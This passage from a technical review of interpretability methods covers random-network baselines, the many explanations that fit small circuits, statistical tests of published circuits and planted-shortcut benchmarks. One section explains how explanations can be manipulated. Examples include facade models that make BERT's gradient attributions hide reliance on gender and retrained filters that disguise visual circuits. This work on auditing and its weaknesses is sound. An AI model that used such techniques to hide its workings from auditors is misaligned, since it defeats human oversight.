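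In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose along with the model's accuracy on the task and came close to 100% only after full training. In contrast, the most complex map, with eight layers, had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers also reached perfect IIA, but only later in training.

A small network trained to compare pairs of vectors showed a similar pattern. With random weights, it reached more than 80% under the most complex map. One proposed algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer, stayed at about 50% even with a complex map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was too small for this algorithm.

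Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test informative again, but only if the model encodes the variable linearly. There is evidence that models encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and compare it to an older debate about whether a complex probe reads the answer from the model or learns the task itself. They also note that the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Linearity is not a complete safeguard, because earlier studies sometimes found above-chance results on random models.

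### How many explanations fit a tiny network

Even when the network has learned the task and the map is simple, the usual criteria can accept many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Some of them later measured how much circuits vary between samples of prompts.

Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer for every input. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

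It is easy to see where so many interpretations come from. Suppose a neuron has these activations for the four possible inputs:

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the researcher counts activations above 0.75 as 1, the neuron computes "both inputs are 1". With a threshold of 0.5 it copies the first input, and with 0.25 it computes "at least one input is 1". All three descriptions fit the neuron's activations perfectly. Later neurons rule out some combinations of descriptions, but many remain.

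Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for both algorithms. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

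Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of such circuits, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had fewer neurons available for each gate. The problem persisted with more realistic data. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that such exhaustive searches also find many incompatible explanations in random toy networks. This fits the reading that the score is too weak. The interpretations depend on the network's real activations, so the method does not ignore the model, but too many interpretations get a perfect score. Language models process far more varied inputs than the toy networks' four pairs of bits, which should rule out more interpretations. Méloux and colleagues accept that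 their networks may be unrepresentative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show that it does.

They also consider the reply that several explanations can be acceptable if each predicts the model's behaviour or helps researchers control it. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change an output, but it does not help a researcher who claims to have found the algorithm a model learned, because the other explanations that fit equally well describe different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in a different part of the model.

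## Changing an explanation without changing the behaviour

When several explanations fit a model equally well, as in the XOR network, the one a researcher reports depends on the procedure. Someone could also deliberately choose the explanation that suits them. Manipulation experiments test whether a person can change an explanation while the model keeps giving the same answers. The randomization test instead changes what the model computes to see whether the explanation changes too.

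Some researchers alter the input, an approach that goes back at least to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made barely visible changes to images that left the classifier's output roughly the same but produced whatever saliency map they chose. One of their maps spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Other researchers alter the model, as in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) and *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020). Any user can alter an input, but only someone with access to the weights, such as a developer facing an audit, can alter the model.

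### Why the output does not fix the gradient

A gradient is a slope, and the height of a surface at one point does not determine its slope there. Compare two models of two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1, \qquad \tilde{f}(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\cos(1000\,x_2)$$

The outputs of $f$ and $\tilde{f}$ never differ by more than 0.01. But the gradient of $f$ is always $(1, 0)$, while the gradient of $\tilde{f}$ is $(1,\ -10\sin(1000\,x_2))$, so its slope in $x_2$ can be ten times its slope in $x_1$. Replacing $f$ with $\tilde{f}$ would be a manipulation of the model.

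The same function shows how to manipulate an input. If $g$ is the gradient at a point and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, a small change $\delta$ has these effects:

$$\text{output changes by} \approx g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H\, \delta, \qquad \text{gradient changes by} \approx H\delta$$

If $\delta$ is perpendicular to $g$, the first term is zero, and when $\delta$ is small, the second is much smaller than the change in the gradient. At $x_2 = 0$, the gradient of $\tilde{f}$ is $(1, 0)$ and its curvature in $x_2$ is −10,000. Moving $x_2$ to 0.001 lowers the output by less than 0.005 but changes the gradient to $(1, -8.4)$. The second input, which appeared irrelevant, now appears more than eight times as important as the first. Dombrowski and colleagues also trace the problem to the network's geometry and derive an upper bound on how far an explanation can be manipulated.

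IG is much harder to mislead in this example. Its score for $x_2$ is the difference between the cosine terms at the input and at the baseline, which is never more than 0.02. But IG offers no protection against manipulation that exploits regularities in the data. According to a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, fixing a function's values on the data still leaves its slopes free in any direction that leads away from the data. Suppose that $x_1 = x_2$ in every real input. Then all models of the form $(1 - c)\,x_1 + c\,x_2$ give identical answers on real inputs, whatever the value of $c$. At the input $(2, 2)$, with a baseline of zero, gradient × input and IG both give the scores $2(1-c)$ and $2c$:

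| Value of $c$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −8 | 10 |

The paper's remedy is to keep only the part of the explanation that lies along the data. This turns every gradient here into $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the choice of $c$ no longer matters. But the projected gradient cannot show which of the two inputs the model reads, and an auditor may need to know that.

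### Text classifiers with misleading gradients

Someone who controls only the text can't make tiny changes to a word and has to replace whole tokens, but a developer can add something like the cosine term to the model. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT classifiers in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They trained a small transformer, called a "facade model", to give nearly uniform predictions but have large gradients at chosen tokens. They then combined it with the classifier into one model that sums their outputs.

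They tested four tasks: sentiment on SST-2, inference between sentences, answering questions about a passage, and deciding whether a biography described a surgeon or a physician. The merged model's predictions matched the original's 99% of the time for sentiment and 98% for inference. In one version, the facade directed attention to the first token of the text. These are the percentages of texts in which that token had the highest attribution, before and after the merger:

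| Task | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| Inference | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Biographies | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |

IG may resist the facade because the facade's output hardly changes between the baseline and the real text, so its steep slopes mostly cancel when IG averages them. This is likelier than Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is that IG gives the same scores to any two models with the same outputs on all inputs. The plain gradient does this too, but the facade easily misled it. IG did not always resist the facade. When the researchers first trained the original classifier to have small gradients, IG ranked the first token highest in 47.8% of the sentiment texts, though in only 5.6% of the inference texts.

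An auditor using gradient × input could miss the biography classifier's reliance on gender. Wang and colleagues created that reliance by training the classifier on data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. In the original model, gradient × input gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" 15% more attribution than the average token. After the researchers merged the model with a facade that favoured stop words, such as "the" and "of", the pronouns received 56% less than average. IG gave the pronouns 43% more than average before the merger and 54% more after it.

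Wang and colleagues also manipulated the gradient-based explanations of an LSTM, an older type of text model, but they did not test decoder-only models. Attribution patching relies on the same kind of gradient, so a facade inside a decoder-only model would probably inflate the scores of the facade's components. Patching the whole facade directly, instead of estimating the effect from gradients, should expose the error, because the facade's output is nearly the same for every text.

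### Circuits and sparse features

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, manipulated circuits in image classifiers, mainly AlexNet. To find the circuit for a chosen channel, they scored each convolutional filter's importance to that channel by multiplying the filter's weights by their gradients and taking absolute values, then kept the highest-scoring filters. Researchers usually label the channels in such a circuit by the images that activate them most.

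Their first attack changed those images for every channel in a layer, while the classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The circuits mostly stayed the same, and in the example they show, at least half of the displayed channels in each earlier layer were unchanged. They then attacked the scores directly, training the network to lower the ranks of the circuit's original top filters while preserving the network's accuracy and the chosen channel's behaviour. The new ranking of the filters correlated only weakly with the original. The attack worked less well on several circuits at once, so a developer might find it hard to disguise a whole network this way.

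Changing a single token can greatly change which features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are most active. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) replaced or added one token in short texts and compared the most active features before and after. It tested SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, a well-chosen token left only about 20 to 30% of the original top features. A different token could nearly double the number of top features that the text shared with an unrelated text.

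To check whether the model still represented the text in the same way, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations to detect properties such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the attacks, the share of texts in which a probe missed its property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. They conclude that the attacks hardly affect the model's activations, but the probes can't establish this because each measured only one broad property. The attacks changed the SAE's features, which depend only on the activations, so the activations must have changed in some way. Replacing one token can also change a sentence's meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a review, and the features ought to change in such cases.

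The synonym control is therefore more informative. Replacing one word with a synonym left 66 to 73% of the top features in place, so about three in ten changed even though the meaning should have stayed nearly the same. But none of a text's five most active features switched off in the same test, so most of the instability may be among weaker features.

Li and colleagues expect transcoders to have the same weakness but did not test them. If transcoders do have it, two prompts with nearly the same meaning could produce attribution graphs with partly different nodes.

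### Patching through an inactive pathway

Real interventions can expose a misleading gradient, but they can mislead researchers too. Besides patching a whole component, a researcher can patch its activation along a single direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, and $a$ and $a'$ are the component's activations on two prompts, the patched activation is

$$a + \big(v \cdot (a' - a)\big)\, v$$

If this changes the answer as expected, the researcher may conclude that the model stores the relevant information along $v$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this conclusion can fail. Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply returns its input:

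$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit holds $x$ but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output. Only the third carries the signal. If the input is 1 and we patch in the value for the input 5 along the direction that combines the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what the network gives for the input 5, although neither of the patched units carries the signal when the network runs normally. The patch works because it copies information from the first unit into the second, which affects the output.

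Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on IOI, the task with John and Mary. They trained a direction in the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP to encode the order of the two names, and measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit on average.

| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
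|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activity cannot affect the output. Most of the trained MLP direction's effect came from combining such dimensions with a normally inactive pathway. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, which supports the view that the model uses it.

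Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say these cases reflect how networks represent information across many neurons. They argue that directions Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also fail the test. When they remove the ineffective part of the direction for the third unit in the three-unit network, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

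This calculation uses the shortened vector without restoring its length to 1. Wu and colleagues say that restoring it would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss completely:

| Direction | Full patch | Effective part only | Same, with length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second units | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues are still right that the test does not identify the genuine direction in this example. It rejects both directions without rescaling and accepts both with it. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the directions artificial in such a small network, since rotating the hidden units can swap their roles. In GPT-2's MLP, which has many more output dimensions, the rescaled test did separate the two trained directions.

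Wu and colleagues also criticize the measurements. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of criticism in their original paper, where they point out that several components of GPT-2 contribute to the answer, so one can matter without flipping it alone. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on a separate experiment with factual prompts, where each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts.

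The two groups disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they also concluded that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about the order of the names. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it answers, which kept that paper's title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Attribution graphs

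A brief search of recent work found no experiment that deliberately changed a language model's attribution graph while preserving the model's behaviour. This is only weak evidence that none exists.

The closest work is *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares a model's attribution graphs before and after an edit to a fact. In its main example, the edit moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and the differences between the graphs are meant to show which features and edges relate to each city. The edit changes the answer on purpose, so the graph ought to change too. Both graphs use the transcoder trained on the original model, so the immediate effect of editing an MLP layer should appear only in the error nodes, as with a randomized layer.

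Makelov and colleagues showed that simple edits to one layer's weights can change a fact by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact. *Circuit-Diff* uses a related method that edits several layers. If its edits also activate dormant pathways, some of the differences between the graphs would show how the edit works rather than where the model stored the original fact.

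### When the new explanation may be correct

Training a network to change its explanation may also change how the network works, in which case the new explanation may be right. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* addresses this objection by checking the altered model with a form of deletion test.

The objection is correct for the models with $x_1 = x_2$ on all real data. The model with $c = 0$ uses only $x_1$, and the one with $c = 1$ uses only $x_2$. They agree on real data, but on the input $(2, 5)$ the first gives 2 and the second gives 5, so their explanations should differ. The objection fails for the cosine example, because the outputs of $f$ and $\tilde{f}$ stay within 0.01 of each other on every possible input. The gradient of $\tilde{f}$ is its true slope, but it is a bad guide to how the output would change if $x_2$ changed by any noticeable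 amount.

The facade models are much closer to the cosine example. The whole original classifier is still running inside the merged model, and removing the facade would change very few predictions. Wang and colleagues also replaced tokens in order of their gradients. In the original sentiment model, one replacement changed 31.7% of predictions. In the merged model, the first replacement was typically wasted on the first token, and it took two replacements to change a similar share, 31.4%. Ranking words by gradient therefore gave the wrong order of importance, even though the gradients correctly measured the slope of the model's output.

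The objection is harder to dismiss for the visual circuits. Nanfack and colleagues checked that the network kept its accuracy and that the new circuit reproduced the chosen channel's behaviour about as well as the old one had. Both would also be true if training had moved the computation to other filters. Removing the original circuit's filters from the altered network would help show whether it had. If the channel lost its function as it did in the original network, those filters would still be performing the computation, and their low scores would be wrong.

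An experiment that answers the objection has to keep more than the model's ordinary answers fixed. Let $M(x; i)$ be the model's output on input $x$ under an intervention $i$, such as replacing a word or ablating a component, and let $E$ be the explanation. The experiment has to show that

$$M(x; i) \approx \tilde{M}(x; i) \ \text{ for every } i \text{ that } E \text{ makes a claim about}, \quad \text{yet} \quad E(M, x) \neq E(\tilde{M}, x)$$

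The prompts, the baseline and the other settings also have to stay the same. If the explanation involves internal components, each one must have an identifiable counterpart in the altered model so that researchers can apply the same intervention in both models.

With attribution graphs, researchers can avoid the objection by changing only the transcoder, which leaves the model's mechanism unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues did this, with no intent to deceive, when they built two graphs for the Copenhagen analogy. Only one showed the city and country features reinforcing each other. Someone who wanted to hide a step could look for a transcoder that reconstructs the activations equally well but whose graph omits that step. Interventions on the original model could still reveal the step.

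## Which checks a claim about a language model needs

A researcher who reports that a word, an attention head or a circuit mattered should be able to show that the same analysis gives a weaker result where the claim is false. To do this, they need to repeat the whole analysis on a null model, a control that lacks the mechanism in question, and compare the results. Null models differ in what they lack, so the choice depends on the claim.

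### Matching the null model to the claim

| Claim | Null model | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| This word mattered because of what the model learned | Same architecture with random weights | The word's share of the total effect when each word is replaced in turn |
| This head mattered | Randomly chosen heads in the same model | Effect of patching the head |
| This feature exists because the layers compute it | Random layers above the trained embeddings | Accuracy of a probe, or of the feature's description |
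| This circuit does the task | Random circuits of equal size in the same model | Faithfulness on new prompts |
| Fine-tuning taught the model this mechanism | The same model fine-tuned on shuffled labels | The score that supports the claim |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparing a trained model with random networks on probe accuracy for probes, faithfulness for circuits, and, for attribution, the correlation between the scores and the effects of real interventions. This correlation is a good measure of an attribution method's accuracy, but it is a poor statistic for the comparison. A perfect method would have a correlation of 1 on the trained model and on every random network, so the trained model could never score higher. A word's effect on the model's output is a better choice, because it should change when the researcher erases what the model learned.

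Reinitializing the whole network removes everything learned in training but keeps the architecture and a distinct vector for each word. Those vectors were enough for the probes on random BERT models to detect sentiment. Beating this null therefore rules out only that the result came from the architecture and word identity alone.

A model with trained embeddings and random layers is a stricter baseline than a fully random model for claims about what the layers compute. Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 90% on the trained model, 70% on a fully random one and 86% on one with trained embeddings and random layers. Training accounts for 20 points of the accuracy, but the trained layers add only 4 points over random layers applied to the trained embeddings.

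An early checkpoint, a copy of the model from partway through training, already has some general knowledge of language. If it cannot yet do the task but the evidence for the mechanism is as strong as in the final model, the evidence does not depend on the ability it is meant to explain. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so researchers should not treat them as independent samples in a significance test. They can instead plot the evidence score against the model's accuracy.

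Fine-tuning on shuffled labels uses the same pretrained model and procedure but breaks the link between texts and labels. This null suits classifiers such as the BERT models that learned to rate film reviews. Each draw requires a separate fine-tuning run, and a model that has to memorize arbitrary labels may change more than one that learns a simple rule.

Researchers can test claims about single neurons by applying a random rotation to the recorded activations. The rotation mixes the neurons together but preserves everything a linear probe on the whole layer can read. If a score is just as high after rotation, it does not depend on particular neurons.

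### Why a random network is a poor null for circuits

A random network has no behaviour on the task for a circuit to reproduce. Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness by subtracting the fully ablated network's logit difference from both the circuit's and the full network's, then dividing the circuit's result by the full network's. In a random network, all three logit differences are close to zero. If the full network has a logit difference of 0.02 and the ablated network has 0.01, a circuit with 0.05 has a faithfulness of 4, and a circuit with −0.02 has a faithfulness of −3.

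KL divergence has the opposite problem. A network with small random weights gives every token almost the same probability on every prompt. Ablating most of the network hardly changes the output, so every circuit, even an empty one, appears faithful.

Random circuits in the trained model avoid both problems, because the model can do the task and only the choice of edges varies. But they can be too easy to beat, because many randomly chosen edges will not lie on any path from the input to the output. Random circuits should therefore at least connect the input to the output, and a stricter comparison would also match how the edges are distributed across layers.

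### Counting how often chance does as well

The researcher draws $B$ random circuits, scores each one, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null scores at least as high as the observed score}\}}{B + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the observed circuit. If that circuit is no different from the random ones, all $B + 1$ scores come from the same distribution, and the observed circuit's score is equally likely to have any rank among them. With 100 scores in total, its chance of being in the top four is 4%. The formula is valid for any number of draws, but $p$ cannot be smaller than $1/(B + 1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100.

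Suppose a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.85, and 3 of 99 random circuits score at least as high. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + 3}{99 + 1} = 0.04$$

which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the researcher tried 20 circuits and reported the best one, it had 20 chances to look good. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of attempts, which gives $0.05 / 20 = 0.0025$, and the circuit fails. No circuit could have passed with 99 draws, since the smallest possible $p$ is 0.01. Passing would take at least 399 random circuits, none of which matched the score.

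The correction is not excessive here. If about 3% of random circuits reach 0.85, the chance that the best of 20 reaches it is $1 - (96/99)^{20}$, or about 46%. Researchers can also account for the search in the null distribution by making each draw the best of 20 random circuits. In either case, they should compute all the scores on prompts that the search did not use, because a search can fit a circuit to its own prompts, an advantage that random circuits don't have.

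### Tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six circuits. Two were the IOI and greater-than circuits of GPT-2 Small. Two came from toy transformers, one for continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and one for completing Python function documentation (docstring). The last two came from Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuits were known from the start.

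Three of the tests compare a circuit with an ideal. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each outperform the other on half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points, as they should. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains are still statistically related to those of the full model. The minimality test removes each edge of the circuit in turn and compares the effect with that of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

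| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Prompts on which the circuit beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both programs | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |

The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear because the paper's main text lists it as a pass and the appendix lists it as a fail. The appendix also reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges had a significantly larger effect than the random edges.

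The equivalence test is oddly strict because it measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.001 too low on every prompt would fail completely. The test cannot run on ties, so the Tracr circuits, which give exactly the same outputs as their models, pass only by construction.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it. Both tests start from the assumption that the circuit is ideal and reject it only given enough evidence against it, so a circuit can pass because there was too little data. The induction circuit may have passed the independence test for this reason. Its measured dependence rounded to 0.001, the same as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed, but its dataset had only 40 sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests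 miss a real difference. The Bonferroni correction in the minimality test also favours the circuit, because it makes each unnecessary edge harder to detect.

The minimality failures still mattered in practice. Removing about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, or about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, which they built by adding random paths from the input to the output until the circuit reached a chosen size. A circuit passed if they could conclude with 95% confidence that it was more faithful than at least 90% of such random circuits. With 100 random circuits, it had to be more faithful than at least 96. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits passed at 30%. These results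 are strong evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary selections, but they do not show that the circuits are complete or free of unnecessary parts.

Removing a circuit was a less reliable test. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing the same number of edges from the rest of the model. But for IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing everything. Replacing activations with values from a second prompt had this effect, but setting them to zero did not. This is probably because replacing every activation gives the model's normal output for the second prompt, while replacing only some mixes the two prompts and may leave components that oppose the right answer active. A large drop after ablation can therefore come partly from mixing the prompts.

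### Models with a planted answer

Statistical tests can show that an explanation is better than chance, but not that it is correct. To test correctness, researchers need models in which they have deliberately built a known mechanism.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) did this for images in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, using a benchmark called SMERF. Each image shows up to three white objects on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. A rule determines the label. Under one simple rule, the label depends only on the large box. Under a more complex rule, it depends on the large box if the small one is present and on the letter if it is not. They trained classifiers on seven such rules and checked their accuracy on every combination of objects to confirm that each had learned its rule.

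A saliency map counted as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the objects that mattered. On the two simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did not. On the five complex rules, no method succeeded on every combination of objects, except one version of LRP on one rule. IG highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a reader could not have told from its maps which rule the classifier used.

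The plain gradient had passed the 2018 randomization tests, so a method can respond to a model's weights and still point to the wrong part of an image. But SMERF's black background favours methods that multiply by the input, because these methods give black pixels no attribution, while the gradient can spread noise over the whole image. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method fell far short of the threshold on its worst combinations, even for the simple rules.

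In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added two new tokens to the vocabulary of BERT and of an LSTM, and enlarged three datasets by 20% with examples in which these tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token always meant a positive label and the other a negative one. In another version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label, just as the meaning of "3 out of 10" in a review depends on the order of the words.

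To check that the models had learned the shortcut, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. The models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without the extra examples were right half the time, the rate expected by chance. Accuracy on the original data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models could still do the original task.

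The researchers could then measure what share of the planted tokens an attribution method ranked at the top (its precision) and how far down its list the last planted token appeared (its rank). If two tokens were planted and a method ranked them first and seventh, its precision would be 50% and its rank 7. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT. Details such as how a method was reduced to one score per token and which baseline it used could make a large difference. In one ordinary film review, the same word received the highest score from the norm of the gradient and the lowest from gradient × input.

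A planted word is easier to find than most of what a model relies on, because it is rare and fully determines the label, so an attribution method's failure on this test is more informative than a pass. Researchers could run the same test on a decoder-only model by fine-tuning it on texts with planted tokens, which would complement deletion tests.

For circuits, Tracr and the InterpBench benchmark provide transformers whose mechanisms are known. Tracr's programs include one that reverses a sequence and one that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". InterpBench's semi-synthetic models are still much simpler than a pretrained language model. Even when the mechanism is known, the correct list of edges depends on how researchers represent the circuit. One InterpBench circuit has 30 listed edges, but 587 are needed to reproduce its behaviour in a test that keeps or removes individual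 edges.

### When the more faithful circuit behaves worse

Researchers can also use these known circuits to test the faithfulness score itself. In an October preprint, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size on ten InterpBench tasks and on four tasks in language models: IOI, greater-than, docstring and predicting acronyms.

They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's, where lower is better. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model or, for the greater-than task, how often its answer was a valid year. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one that did better on the first measure did worse on the second.

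To test the faithfulness score separately from the circuit search, they first made circuits by swapping some edges of a known circuit for others. When they replaced activations with values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of circuit pairs on the language-model tasks. When they used zeros instead, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on the greater-than task, about as many as random ranking would, and the circuits it ranked higher gave about 26 percentage points fewer valid answers on average.

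They then compared circuits from four discovery methods, including Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. These are the percentages of misranked pairs on the language-model tasks, by the values that replaced the activations outside the circuit:

| Method | Values from other prompts | Mean values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
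| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Many of the small reversals in the first column could be noise. The average loss in those pairs was between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a difference of one point is three answers out of 300. If two equally good circuits disagree on nine answers, one of them will be right on at least six of the nine by chance about half the time.

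The "worse" circuit can also be the more faithful one by a reasonable measure, such as KL divergence from the full model's output. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 gets the answer wrong, but its divergence is only 0.0008, compared with 0.80 for a circuit that gets the answer right with 0.95 and 0.05. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree. Their behavioural measure also requires replacing everything outside the circuit, so it cannot be a neutral standard for judging such replacements.

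The large losses are harder to dismiss. In the experiment with edited circuits, 333 of the 2,879 misranked language-model pairs had a loss of at least five points even when the replacement values came from other prompts. When the replacement values were zeros, 10,607 of the 16,234 misranked pairs had a loss that large.

Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to replacing everything around a circuit, which changes the inputs the circuit receives. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. For 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would help show how easily any ranking can be reversed.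 They also point out that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself.

Faithfulness can still rule out a circuit that clearly fails, but it is not a sound basis for choosing between circuits with similar scores. Adding other metrics does not solve this if they all use the same intervention. KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probabilities all ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of the comparisons between discovered circuits on the language-model tasks. Varying the replacement values and reporting how often the circuit gives the model's answer are more useful.

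How well a published circuit does depends heavily on the measure. The IOI circuit failed all three of the strict tests by Shi and colleagues, but it gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of Geng and colleagues' prompts. It probably picks the right name by a smaller margin than the full model does. The docstring circuit failed more seriously, agreeing with its model on only 34% of prompts.

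### The checks in order

A published claim about what happens inside a model needs all of these checks, starting with the ones that take the least effort. Researchers can skip some of them while they are still looking for hypotheses.

1. State the question and the baseline. For a word, this means specifying the output and what replaces the word. For a circuit, it means specifying the prompts, the replacement values and the metric. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may come from methods that answer different questions. This step costs no computation, and it prevents researchers from changing the question after they have seen the result.

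2. Run the null models. This can rule out that the architecture, the embeddings or a lucky selection of edges produced the result. Scoring 99 random circuits on 100 prompts takes 9,900 forward passes, and Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one GPU. Random networks are also cheap for probes and gradients. For sparse autoencoders and transcoders, each draw requires a new training run, so researchers may be able to afford only a few draws and should then report the scores without a p-value.

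3. Compare the estimates with real interventions. This can rule out that a score comes from saturation, cancellation or a misleading gradient. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that ACDC needs a forward pass for each candidate edge. For GPT-2 Small, that is up to 32,491 passes. Patching a sample of 200 components takes 200 passes per prompt, and the sample should include components with low estimates.

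4. Resample the prompts and repeat the analysis. This can rule out that the result depends on a few unusual examples. If researchers have saved the scores for each prompt, they can draw new samples from them without running the model again. Fresh prompts and paraphrases are a better test but require the whole analysis each time, so ten repetitions cost ten times as much. For circuits, researchers should report which edges recur and how well each circuit works on the other samples.

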